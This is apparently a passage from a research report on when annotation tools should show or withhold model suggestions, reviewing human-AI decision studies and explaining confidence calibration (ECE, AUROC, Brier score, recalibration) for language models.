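Neither study included people who saw every suggestion, no suggestions, or suggestions chosen by confidence. The studies show that the gate can match or beat letting people request help themselves, but not that it beats those simpler policies.

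### Asking for the annotator's answer first

A larger experiment did include several of these comparisons. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked 1,096 online workers to estimate, in steps of 10%, the risk that defendants released before trial would break the terms of their release. Each worker read short descriptions of 50 defendants. An algorithm trained on past cases could then show its estimate, and the worker could revise the answer.

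The gate used the worker's first answer as well as the description and the algorithm's estimate. Noti and Chen trained it on 6,250 predictions from an earlier experiment to recognise when the algorithm had been closer to the truth than the person. Other workers saw the algorithm's estimate on every case, on randomly chosen cases or not at all. For a fifth group, a perfect gate used the real outcome to show the estimate only when it was better than the worker's. No project could build that gate, but this group's results show how much a better one might help.

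The linear score is 1 minus the error, and the quadratic score is 1 minus the squared error. A prediction of 30% for someone who kept to the terms scores 0.7 on the first and 0.91 on the second.

| When workers saw the algorithm's estimate | Linear score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | 0.719 |
| On random cases | 0.578 | 0.755 |
| On every case | 0.578 | 0.770 |
| When the learned gate chose | 0.622 | 0.781 |
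| When the perfect gate chose | 0.653 | 0.825 |

The learned gate showed workers the algorithm's estimate in 37% of cases. Workers scored better with the gate than when they saw the estimate every time or at random, so showing less advice was not enough by itself to match the gate's results. With the gate, workers did about as well as the algorithm alone, which scored about 0.60 on the linear measure and 0.80 on the quadratic one.

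The gate also reduced false positives but increased false negatives. If a prediction above 30% counts as high risk, workers with the learned gate wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38% when workers saw every estimate. But they missed 51% of those who broke the terms, up from 42%. An annotation project that counts labels would need to check for this change, because a gate can improve the average score and still make one label too rare.

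Workers also followed advice more often when it was scarce. When they saw the estimate on every case and it differed from their own, they switched to that exact estimate 30.5% of the time. With the learned gate, they did so 73.5% of the time. The gate chose cases where advice was likely to be useful, which could explain part of the gap, but the rate was still 68.3% when cases were chosen at random. Within that random group, workers who happened to get advice less often were more likely to follow it, though the correlation was modest (−0.23).

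If annotators behave the same way, *g* and *d* depend on the gate. A project might measure them while showing every suggestion, then hide two-thirds and find that people accept the remaining ones more readily, including the wrong ones.

Repeated suggestions can pull people towards the model even on items where they haven't yet seen its answer. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero. Workers who never saw its estimates predicted zero in 10.5% of cases, and these predictions were more accurate than their average. Workers who saw its estimate every time almost stopped predicting zero in the answers they gave before seeing it, while those with the learned gate still did in 11% of cases. Showing fewer suggestions seems to limit this effect.

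The main drawback of this design for annotation is the time it takes. The annotator has to label every item before the gate can act, so a suggestion can improve a label but can't save the annotator the work of producing one.

### Advice that people will accept

A suggestion does no good if the annotator rejects it, and considering it still takes effort. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) describes a system called TeamRules that takes both facts into account. TeamRules learns short if-then rules and offers advice on an item only if a rule applies and the person is more likely than not to accept it.

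During training, the system weights an error more heavily where the person would probably follow the advice. It also adds a penalty, *α*, each time the advice contradicts the person's own judgment, set as a fraction of the penalty for a mistake. At *α* = 1, even a successful correction has no net benefit, so the system should show no advice.

On the 800 confident items in the batch, suggestions would contradict the original annotators at least 98 times, counting the 61 repairable errors and the 37 correct judgments at risk. With *g* and *d* at 0.4, showing them would produce a net gain of 9.6 correct labels. If annotators judge each item first and then weigh the suggestion, showing suggestions is worthwhile only if the burden of a contradiction is less than about a tenth of the harm of a mistake.

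Wolczynski and colleagues tested the system on three real datasets and two artificial ones, but simulated all the human behaviour. Some simulated people accepted advice where their own judgment was poor and rejected it where their judgment was good. Others did the opposite, and a middle group was sensible most of the time. These are the error rates on a set of loan decisions when contradictions cost nothing:

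| Simulated person | Working alone | Advice on every item | TeamRules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts advice where it is needed | 22.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Is sensible most of the time | 22.9% | 24.1% | 21.1% |
| Accepts advice where it isn't needed | 22.0% | 41.2% | 22.0% |

People who always know when to follow advice do best when they see all of it, so a gate that withholds some suggestions only hurts them. The gate helps people who are less able to tell good advice from bad. For the group that was worst at judging advice, it learned to show no suggestions at all, which prevented very poor results.

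These simulations illustrate the logic well but can't show how large the benefit would be with real annotators. Most of the results also assume that the system knows exactly which advice a person will accept. The team reports that TeamRules still beat the alternatives when it had to estimate this.

### A gate for each annotator

The average across annotators may be a poor guide to any particular one. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) estimated *h* separately for each person and item. Participants used five facts about someone, such as age and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant judged 20 people alone, and the system turned those answers into simple rules that the participant could correct. Its estimate of *h* for a new case was the rules' accuracy on ten similar cases with known answers.

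In a preliminary test on 30 people, the team looked at cases where either the person or the AI was right, but not both. Comparing *a* with the estimated *h* identified which one was right 76.4% of the time, versus 66.7% for a fixed threshold on the AI's confidence.

The main experiment had 289 valid participants in five groups. One group saw the AI's prediction only when the system rated the AI as more likely to be right than the person. On other items, the group saw an explanation of the prediction but not the prediction itself. This group was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 72.1% for people without help and 72.0% for people who saw every prediction with its confidence. The gain over people who saw every prediction fell just short of significance (*p* = .078), but showing predictions selectively did significantly reduce agreement with wrong ones.

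When the system favoured the person but the AI was right, the group that wasn't shown the prediction did worse than two groups that were. One of those two groups had to answer first whenever the system favoured the person, and saw the prediction afterwards. This group scored 76.7%, the highest of the five groups and significantly higher than the group that saw every prediction with its confidence. When it is unclear whether a suggestion will help, delaying it may be better than hiding it.

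*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes Modiste, a system that learns about each person during the task. It starts with no information about the person. After each answer, it updates its estimate of how often the person errs on similar items with each kind of help. It usually picks the kind with the lowest estimated error, but sometimes tries one it has used less.

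The team tested Modiste on 80 people. Thirty of them classified animal photographs that the team had altered so that a model's prediction was useful for some animals and other people's answers were useful for others. In this task, the better of Modiste's two versions led to significantly fewer errors than every alternative. However, the team designed the task to reward personalized choices, and each group had only five people.

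The other 50 participants answered questions in mathematics, biology, computer science and foreign policy, with or without answers from an early OpenAI language model. Most did better on nearly everything when they saw the model's answers, and Modiste was no better on average than always showing them. But it did learn to hide the answers from some people who were good at mathematics, the one subject where the model was weak.

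Modiste needs immediate feedback on whether each answer was right. Annotation projects usually can't provide this, because they wouldn't need the labels if the right answers were already known. A project could mix in items that experts have already labelled, but the gate would then learn only from those. All these methods need right answers of some kind, which aren't available for tasks without a single correct answer.

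### Testing a gate with random display

A project can test whether its gate helps without building an elaborate model. It can take a sample of items with expert labels, divide them by whether the model is confident or uncertain, and randomly choose whether to show the suggestion each time an annotator labels an item. Comparing accuracy with and without suggestions in each group then shows where they help. Suggestions may help in both groups or in neither, which a test of one policy alone would not reveal.

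The same data give *g* and *d*. Suppose that, on items where the suggestion is right, annotators are 70% accurate when it is hidden and 82% accurate when they see it. Showing the suggestion then removes a net 12 of every 30 errors, so *g* is 0.4. On items where the suggestion is wrong, *d* is the fall in accuracy when annotators see it, divided by their accuracy when it is hidden. Because this calculation treats items with right and wrong suggestions separately, it doesn't assume that annotators and the model make errors independently.

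Such a test needs more labels than a small pilot can provide. In the batch, suggestions on the uncertain items reduce the original annotators' accuracy from 70% to 66%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level, a project needs about 2,130 labels with suggestions and another 2,130 without. To detect the rise from 92% to 93.2% on the confident items, it needs roughly 7,500 of each. Several annotators can label the same item, so the project can use far fewer expert labels.

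These figures are correct only if every label is independent, but labels from the same person tend to resemble each other. If each annotator works only with or only without suggestions, the project needs more labels, because one group may contain better annotators. If each person labels 50 items and the correlation between any two of that person's results is 0.02, the required number roughly doubles, to about 4,200 labels in each condition.

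Showing each annotator suggestions on only some items removes most of this problem, since each person serves as their own comparison. But Noti and Chen found that seeing suggestions on some items can change people's unaided answers on the others. A project can check for this by adding a group that never sees suggestions and comparing its labels with the other annotators' unaided labels.

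## Do annotators judge independently once a suggestion is withheld?

Every gate depends on the assumption that when it hides a suggestion, people label the item as if there were no model. The calculations for the batch of 1,000 items depend on it too. Under the confident-only policy, they count 140 correct labels on the 200 uncertain items, the same as if the project had never used a model. If annotators' accuracy on those items fell from 70% to 65%, the policy would lose 10 correct labels and do no better than showing every suggestion. At 64%, it would do no better than showing none.

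Many published results rest on the assumption that people answer the same way when a suggestion is withheld as when they work without the model. Researchers collect people's answers and the model's answers separately, then calculate what would have happened if a gate had decided which suggestions to show. Where the gate would have hidden a suggestion, they use the answer the person gave without the model. They can test hundreds of gates on the same answers without collecting new ones, but nobody in the data had a suggestion withheld.

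Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated decisions in the emergency departments of two American hospitals. In one task, a model predicted which patients would return within 30 days if sent home, and a second "auditor" model chose which predictions to hide. The doctors' own decisions came from hospital records. In the simulation, doctors shown a prediction worse than their own assessment always accepted it for patients with certain risk factors, such as old age, and accepted it 20% of the time for others. When the auditor hid the prediction, the simulation used the doctor's recorded decision.

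At one hospital, the doctors' decisions about sending patients home scored 0.905 on AUROC, which measures how well decisions or scores separate two groups (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Showing every prediction lowered this to 0.814, and the best auditor raised it to 0.914. The gain over doctors working alone was only 0.009, so a small change in how doctors behave when a prediction is missing could cancel it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge they didn't model how people interpret a missing alert. They warn that users might ignore predictions that appear only some of the time, or start to assume that any prediction they see is right.

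### Clinicians who knew the model was deferring

Jabbour and colleagues tested the assumption on 259 clinicians, about three-quarters of them physicians and most of the rest physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Each read nine cases drawn from real patients with acute respiratory failure, which pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause alone or together. The clinicians therefore made three decisions per patient, on whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids.

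Clinicians assessed the first three cases without a model. For the other six, a model scored each of the three conditions from 0 (unlikely) to 100 (likely). Clinicians were randomly assigned to see either every score or a version with some scores replaced by the message "the model defers to you". Before they could continue, those in the second group had to choose the correct meaning of this message, which was that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should judge for themselves.

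The gate used the known diagnoses to withhold 28 of the model's 135 predictions, and only about 11% of those were right. A gate based on the model's confidence would hide far more correct predictions. In the batch, for instance, 60% of the suggestions on uncertain items are right. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a gate that hides very few correct predictions. The gate also displayed some incorrect ones. An appendix gives the accuracy of the displayed predictions as 91%, although the main text says that the gate withheld every incorrect prediction.

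These results are for the conditions on which the model was mostly wrong. A false negative is a condition the patient had but the clinician didn't treat, and a false positive is treatment for a condition the patient didn't have.

| | Accuracy | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Mostly wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| The same predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

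Withholding the predictions prevented the extra false positives but none of the extra false negatives. When a patient had a condition that the model wrongly rated unlikely, clinicians who saw "the model defers to you" missed it about as often as those who saw the prediction. They seem to have read the message as a weak "no", even though they had just confirmed that it wasn't one.

Jabbour and colleagues' second explanation is that clinicians blamed the conditions with visible scores for the patient's breathlessness because those conditions came to mind more easily. This could also happen in annotation when someone assigns several labels to the same text and sees suggestions for only some of them. It is less of a concern when each item needs one label.

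The evidence that overall accuracy fell is weaker. The rise in false negatives from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The team also reports no test of whether 55% was significantly better than 50%. The accuracy figures and error rates come from separate statistical models and are slightly inconsistent. Someone with 42% false negatives and 41% false positives should be right 58 or 59% of the time, not 55%.

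The unaided cases always came first, and no group worked through all nine cases without the model. Tiredness or haste may therefore explain some of the later increase in false negatives in both groups. It can't explain why one group had more false positives than the other, because clinicians were randomly assigned to the groups.

An exploratory analysis suggests that experience with decision-support tools may help. When the model deferred, false negatives rose from 30% to 43% among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice, but only from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. The experienced group's accuracy also returned to its original 61%. These clinicians were older and more likely to be men and physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference between the groups. If the difference is real, annotators on a long project might learn to give less weight to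 a missing suggestion. Medical training didn't offer the same protection, as false negatives rose by 11 points among physicians and 10 among the others.

### A message that made people more accurate

In the wildlife study, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, a similar message raised people's accuracy on the difficult photographs by 3.5 percentage points.

The model had deferred on all 80 photographs, but the participants didn't know that. Each saw 20 with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with its prediction and 20 with both. The researchers assigned the photographs to these conditions at random, so the note gave no information about whether a photograph contained an animal. They believe people took the note as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but they didn't record how long people spent on the photographs. The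 clinicians also rated cases as slightly more difficult when the model deferred, so people in both studies may have read the message this way.

Extra attention probably helps more with photographs than with patient charts. Someone who looks longer at a photograph may spot a distant antelope, but a clinician who rereads a chart may be no closer to knowing whether the patient has pneumonia. Annotators also had only one question to answer per photograph, so there were no other predictions on the screen to distract them.

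The two studies also used different baselines. The clinicians made their unaided decisions before they saw the model. The wildlife study's baseline was photographs labelled without a message, by people who already knew about the model and had its predictions on other photographs. The study therefore measures the effect of the message, but can't show whether those people judged as they would have in a project with no model. Its main results also combine missed animals with false alarms, so they wouldn't reveal a shift from one to the other like the one among the clinicians.

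The researchers doubt that their result would hold for other datasets or levels of expertise, although two experts who took the same survey also did better when they knew that the model had deferred. The wildlife study is a closer match for a task with one label per item, such as sorting tweets by stance. Under the confident-only policy, a gain of 3.5 points on the 200 uncertain items in the batch would add 7 correct labels, while a loss of 7 points would remove 14 and leave the project worse off than if it had shown no suggestions.

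### When there seems to be nothing to label

An interface may also leave out a suggestion without showing a message. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues studied this in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021). The participants, 18 medical students and recent graduates, marked the medical terms in hospital notes and matched each to one of more than 400,000 standard concepts. In the sentence "Pt given carbo ia for her TNBC", for instance, they had to recognise "carbo" as the drug carboplatin.

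In the second stage of the study, most participants received notes in which the software had already marked and labelled about three-quarters of the terms. The software made suggestions only for terms that exactly matched an entry in a medical vocabulary. Participants had to find the remaining, more difficult terms themselves. This is close to a policy of showing suggestions only where the model is confident.

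Participants who received suggestions marked a median of 58% of the terms that had no suggestion, while those who worked entirely without suggestions marked 74% of the same terms. This comparison would be weak by itself because only three people were in the second group, but the study also compared people with their own earlier work. Among those who had started to receive suggestions, the share of such terms they marked fell by an average of 12% between the two stages, and only one person improved. Among those who hadn't, the share rose by 4%.

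Participants were unaware of the change. In the exit survey, everyone who had received suggestions said that the suggestions made the remaining terms easier to mark. One participant, whose share had dropped from 63% to 37%, reported double-checking for unannotated parts. A project therefore can't find out by asking annotators whether its suggestions have this effect.

The usual summary figures may not show this either. People with suggestions found slightly more terms overall because they rarely missed the ones the software had marked. The dataset improved where the software was already good but got worse where human help was needed. If the team then trained a new model on these labels, it would learn to miss many of the same terms.

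This problem is more serious when annotators have to find the things they label, such as phrases in a text or objects in a photograph, because they can easily miss one that has no suggestion. Annotators who label whole tweets have to give each one a label before moving on, even if it has no suggestion.

The first stage of the study showed a related effect. People marked every term themselves and then saw ten possible labels for it. For one group, Levy and colleagues removed the right label from some of the lists. When the right label was missing, people looked beyond the list 73% of the time on terms that the software normally handled well, compared with 82% on terms that it normally handled badly. They correctly marked and labelled only 53% of the terms whose right label was missing, compared with 76% for the other groups on the same terms. Some people in this group concluded that no suitable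 label existed.

### What a missing suggestion reveals

An annotator who treats a missing suggestion as a clue may be acting rationally. Suppose a project is looking for threats in 1,000 messages, 300 of which contain one. The model is uncertain about 40% of the threats (120 messages), perhaps because many depend on context, but about only 10% of the other messages (70).

| | Confident-only policy | Uncertain-only policy |
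|---|---|---|
| Messages without a suggestion | 190 | 810 |
| Threats among them | 120 | 180 |
| Chance that such a message is a threat | 63% | 22% |

Under the confident-only policy, suggestions are missing on 40% of threats and 10% of other items, so a missing suggestion raises the chance of a threat from 30% to 63%. An annotator who has worked this out could use it to improve her labels. If she would otherwise put the chance of a threat at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, she could multiply the odds by four (40% divided by 10%) and reach 50%.

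But this is correct only if the model's uncertainty gives her new information. If an ambiguous joke made both her and the model unsure, she would be counting the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did with the predictions they saw. Her label would also be less useful as an independent check on the model, even though she never saw its answer.

People may also draw the wrong conclusion from a missing suggestion. The clinicians apparently took a deferral to mean that the condition was less likely. That would be a serious mistake in this example, because most messages without a suggestion are threats. If annotators missed an extra 11% of the 120 uncertain threats, matching the clinicians' increase in false negatives, the dataset would lose about 13 threats.

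Annotators learn less about the label from a missing suggestion under the uncertain-only policy, since it lowers the chance of a threat only from 30% to 22%. But an annotator who knows the rule also knows that the model is confident, and can often guess which label it predicted. If a message looks harmless at first glance, she may assume the model labeled it harmless too and stop reading. The hidden suggestion could then anchor her almost as much as a visible one.

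None of these experiments tested that possibility. The clinicians' gate hid predictions that were mostly wrong, the wildlife study used photographs on which the model was uncertain, and Levy and colleagues' software left out suggestions for the harder terms. This is a serious gap in the case for the uncertain-only policy, which hides suggestions on the 800 of 1,000 items where the model is confident. If annotators became one percentage point less accurate on those items, the project would lose 8 correct labels.

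Under the assignment policy, annotators see only uncertain items, so the lack of a suggestion can't help them tell one item from another. But they may still misjudge how common threats are. An annotator who expects threats in 30% of messages, when 63% of those in her queue contain them, may be too reluctant to report them.

### Hiding the rule or hiding more suggestions

A project could avoid telling annotators how the gate works, but they may form their own theories. Levy and colleagues' participants learned from practice which terms the software usually recognised, and this affected how hard they searched. Explaining the gate clearly doesn't fully solve the problem either, since the clinicians had passed a test on what the message meant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that more thorough training might help.

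Hiding some confident suggestions at random would make a missing suggestion less informative. These are the effects in the example with threats, under the confident-only policy:

| Share of confident suggestions hidden at random | Chance that a message without a suggestion is a threat |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| One in ten | 51% |
| One in four | 42% |
| Half | 35% |

The drawback is that the project loses some useful suggestions. In the batch, with *g* and *d* both at 0.5, the suggestions on confident items add 12 correct labels and save 4,400 seconds. Hiding a quarter of these suggestions would lose 3 of the correct labels and 1,100 seconds of the time saved.

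Hiding some suggestions at random would also do little to help annotators who treat every missing suggestion as a "no", and would give them more chances to make that mistake. It is easier to justify for a small share of items, where it also provides data for a randomised test of the gate. If a sample has expert labels, the project team can first check whether positives are more common among items without suggestions. If the model is uncertain on the same share of positives and negatives, annotators can't infer anything about the label from a missing suggestion, so there is no need to disguise it.

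A more reliable solution is to ask for the annotator's label before revealing whether there will be a suggestion, as Noti and Chen did with predictions about defendants. A missing suggestion then can't influence her first answer on that item. For tasks that involve finding things, Levy and colleagues propose that one annotator work without suggestions and a second use them to add whatever the first missed. Both designs give up most of the time suggestions could save, so they make more sense when accuracy is the main concern.

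### Marking uncertain suggestions instead of hiding them

The project could also show every suggestion and mark the uncertain ones, so annotators would have no missing suggestions to interpret. In the wildlife study, some photographs came with both the model's prediction and a note that it had deferred. Calculations from the published averages suggest that people were right on about 59% of these, compared with about 56% when they saw the prediction without the note. Marking an uncertain prediction therefore seems to have helped, but people were right more often, 61.9% of the time, when they saw the note without the prediction.

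Other attempts to warn people about uncertain labels have been less successful. Levy and colleagues showed one group of five participants a symbol beside each suggested label, marking the software's confidence as high or low. About 90% of the high-confidence labels and 70% of the low-confidence ones were correct. The symbols did not noticeably change how often people fixed wrong labels, and one participant admitted paying them little attention. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers also showed no sign of taking more care when the model's confidence was low.

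The most encouraging results come from *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, the study that put red borders on uncertain boxes and blue borders on the rest. Its 120 crowd workers corrected the model's boxes around cars and other objects in street photographs, and half of the workers did so without the colours. The model's original boxes had an 86.9% overlap with carefully redrawn ones. This rose to 88.3% after correction without colours and 89.0% after correction with them. People who saw the colours were also about 7% faster, taking 24.8 seconds per photograph compared with 26.7.

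These gains are small and somewhat fragile. When the researchers accounted for the initial quality of the model's boxes, the improvement in quality was no longer significant over all the photographs (*p* = .136), though it was significant on the harder two-thirds (*p* = .040). The gain in speed was not significant in a stricter test (*p* = .086). No group worked with the uncertain boxes hidden, so the study can't show whether marking them is better than hiding them.

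There is stronger evidence that the colours changed where people put their effort. People were more likely to adjust the uncertain boxes when the colours were shown. Without them, they tended to adjust boxes that were already good and leave the uncertain ones alone. This may explain why marking worked here but not for medical terms or fact-checking. A badly placed box is easy to recognise on a close look, so drawing attention to it is often enough. But someone who doesn't know the right medical concept may see a warning symbol and still have no better answer.

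The colours also led people to adjust fewer of the blue boxes. This saves time if the boxes are good, but makes a misplaced blue box more likely to stay in the dataset. The researchers suggest occasionally asking annotators to review blue boxes and tracking how often they correct them. A project that marks uncertain suggestions would need this check as much as one that follows the confident-only policy.

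## What a badly calibrated model does to each policy

In the batch of 1,000 items, the model is right on 95% of the items where it is confident. People running a real project rarely know that figure in advance. They have only the model's confidence scores, which may be too high or too low overall, or may fail to separate right suggestions from wrong ones.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two models label the same 100 tweets and each gets 80 right. Model A has a confidence of 0.80 on every tweet. It is perfectly calibrated because 80% of its labels are right, but its scores don't show which ones. Model B has a confidence of 0.99 on its 80 right labels and 0.90 on its 20 wrong ones. It is poorly calibrated because every label with a score of 0.90 is wrong, but a threshold of 0.95 would separate all its right labels from its wrong ones. The ability to rank right answers above wrong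 ones is called *discrimination*, and only model B has it.

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts the items into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where *n* is the number of items and *n*ᵦ the number in bin *b*. Model A scores 0, and model B scores 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.90, or about 0.19.

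AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(κ_right > κ_wrong) + ½ P(κ_right = κ_wrong).

Model A scores 0.5, the chance level, and model B scores 1. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports both measures because a model like A can have an ECE of zero and still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

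Many studies instead report the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better. Because the score combines both properties, it may not show which one is causing a poor score. Models A and B score almost the same (0.160 and 0.162), even though only B's confidence would be useful to a gate.

### Thresholds and quotas

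Scores that are consistently too high can still rank items in the same order. In the earlier example of selective prediction, 400 items had a confidence of 0.99, 400 had 0.91, 100 had 0.70 and 100 had 0.50, and each score matched the model's accuracy. If an overconfident model shrank the gap between each score and 1 to a quarter of its size, the scores would be roughly 0.998, 0.98, 0.93 and 0.88, in the same order.

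A gate that picks the 20% of items with the lowest confidence still picks the same 200, but a gate with a fixed threshold of 0.90 now lets through 900 items with 70 wrong answers, up from 800 with 40. Under the assignment policy, 30 more errors would enter the dataset without anyone seeing them. Under the uncertain-only policy, annotators would get help on 100 items instead of 200.

A quota is safer than a threshold when the model's scores are inflated. However, it always treats the same share of items as confident, no matter how bad the model is on them. The quota protects the choice of items from the inflation, but the project still has to check whether the model's suggestions on those items are good enough to use.

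### The batch with an overconfident model

Suppose the model is right on only 80% of the 800 confident items, although its scores there still average 0.95. Annotators are right on 92% of them, as before, and *g* and *d* are both 0.4. Under the assignment policy, the model now gets 640 of the 800 right, and the annotators' 140 on the uncertain items bring the total to 780. Under the confident-only policy, the formula for the change in accuracy gives

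800 × (0.8 × 0.08 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.92 × 0.4) ≈ −38,

which takes the annotators from 876 correct labels to 838. The same calculation for each policy gives:

| Policy | Model 95% right on confident items | Model 80% right on confident items |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | 900 | 780 |
| Confident-only | 886 | 838 |
| No suggestions | 876 | 876 |
| Uncertain-only | 868 | 868 |

An overconfident model hurts the two policies that benefit from a good one. For each percentage point of accuracy the model loses on the confident items, the assignment policy produces 8 more wrong labels. The confident-only policy produces about 3 more, because annotators reject some of the wrong suggestions. Both policies do worse than unaided annotators once the model's accuracy drops below 92%, so three points of overconfidence are enough to erase the benefit.

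Poor calibration doesn't hurt the uncertain-only policy, because annotators never see the model's confident suggestions, which are the ones that have become worse. This is perhaps the best argument for the policy, since a confidently wrong model is hard to notice.

The policy fails by withholding suggestions that people needed. Suppose inflated scores lift 100 of the 200 uncertain items over the threshold, so their suggestions disappear. In the earlier example, the second group of annotators was right on only 40% of the uncertain items, and suggestions added 16 correct labels across the 200. Hiding half of the suggestions would lose about 8 of those labels. But the labels on the 100 affected items would be no worse than if the project had never had a model, provided that people work as well when a suggestion is missing. The other two policies can leave a project worse off than having no model.

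If a benefit gate compares the model's stated confidence (95%) with the annotator's accuracy (92%), it shows suggestions that do harm. If it instead uses the project's measurements of how suggestions affect the labels, it will hide them, and the result will be 876.

These figures assume that annotators react to the worse suggestions as they did to the better ones. With one suggestion in five wrong, they might become more careful. If *d* fell to about 0.14 and *g* stayed at 0.4, the confident-only policy would do no harm. Under the assignment policy, more careful annotators would not offset the harm in this way.

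Underconfidence is less dangerous. If the model's confidence scores are lower than its accuracy, the assignment policy sends people items that the model would have labelled well, and the confident-only policy hides suggestions that would have helped. Both policies waste time and may lose some accuracy, but neither adds errors that unaided annotators wouldn't have made. The uncertain-only policy benefits because its suggestions are better than expected. The benefit is smaller if annotators dismiss good suggestions because they know the model is uncertain about all the ones they see.

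### What recalibration can repair

A project can correct scores that are too high or too low by comparing them with known answers. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve that turns each score into an estimated chance of being right. *Isotonic regression* fits a step-shaped curve that never falls. *Temperature scaling* uses a single number to make all the scores more or less extreme. On the overconfident batch, any method that worked would replace 0.95 with about 0.80. The project would then see that its annotators do better alone on those items.

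None of these methods can separate right answers from wrong ones with the same score, and isotonic regression may merge scores that used to differ. If the ranking carries no information, as on Xu and colleagues' transcripts of suspicious assistants, the best possible correction gives every item the model's average accuracy. The result is model A, which is calibrated but gives a gate no basis for choosing between items.

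Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) found a similar problem in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*. They had language models rate texts from 0 to 100 for qualities such as politeness, formality and hate speech, and counted a rating as right if it fell within a set distance of the human one. Platt scaling often reduced the ECE from above 0.4 to below 0.03, but it also squeezed the confidence scores into a narrow range around the average accuracy. They call this "resolution collapse" and recommend temperature scaling, which keeps the scores further apart.

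Their figures don't really support that advice. For the stated confidence of GPT-5-mini, Platt scaling cut the Brier score from 0.485 to 0.157, while temperature scaling only cut it to 0.249. A model that gave every rating a 50% chance of being right would score 0.25. Platt scaling also keeps items in their original order as long as its curve rises, so it is very unlikely to have destroyed the scores' ability to separate right ratings from wrong ones. More likely, the scores contained little information to begin with, and correcting them revealed this.

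Recalibration also needs correct answers that the model hasn't trained on, as *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a benchmark for checking company reports against accounting standards, points out. *HyPAC* (2026) uses such answers to set a threshold directly. For each possible threshold, it calculates an upper limit on the error if the language model labelled the items on the confident side and an expert labelled the rest. It then picks the threshold that gives the model the most items while keeping that limit within the user's tolerance. Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, this works even if the scores are inflated.

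A check of 160 confident tweets, like the earlier one, would catch the severe overconfidence in the table, but a project would need more labels to show that the confident-only policy helps. In the earlier check, the model's true accuracy could have been as low as 91%, which is below the annotators' 92%.

### How far to trust a language model's confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one, but the score is usually too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that commercial models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and slightly underconfident on the easiest ones. A project that set its threshold on easy pilot items would therefore let through too many mistakes once harder items arrived.

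More accurate models aren't necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could know the answer to. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several reasonably accurate models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting honest confidence.

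Even a very overconfident model can rank items usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometry, then try to resolve 87 of them. Its estimates were far too high, but their AUROC was 0.714, meaning that if we pick one conjecture it resolved and one it didn't, there is about a 71% chance that it had rated the resolved one higher. A quota could use such scores, but a fixed threshold that took them at face value would fail.

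The most relevant evidence for annotation comes from Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*. Five models labelled about 2,500 messages that teachers had sent to an AI system, using a list of 72 possible labels, and gave a confidence for each label. The scores behaved very differently from one model to the next:

- With Claude Opus 4.8, human coders agreed with 17% of the labels in the lowest confidence range and 83% of those at 0.9 or above.
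- GPT-4o never gave a confidence above 0.9. Its scores were informative, with agreement rising from 27% to 64%, but a threshold of 0.9 would have sent every one of its labels to a person.
- Gemini 3.5 Flash gave more than 91% of its labels a confidence of at least 0.7, and agreement hardly changed between 0.5 and 0.9. Moving a threshold within that range would change how many suggestions people saw but barely improve their quality.

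A project that switches models can't keep its old threshold, even if the task stays the same. These figures measure agreement with human coders, who also make mistakes, so they only approximate accuracy.

Small models may be even worse calibrated. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Simple classifiers applied to the same models' internal activity could tell right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, so the models contain some information about likely mistakes that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

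A project can also estimate confidence by running the model many times on each item and measuring how often its answers match. Jain and colleagues got fairly well-calibrated scores this way. Xu and colleagues compared this method with the model's stated confidence and chose the latter, which had the lowest Brier score (0.174) after isotonic recalibration.

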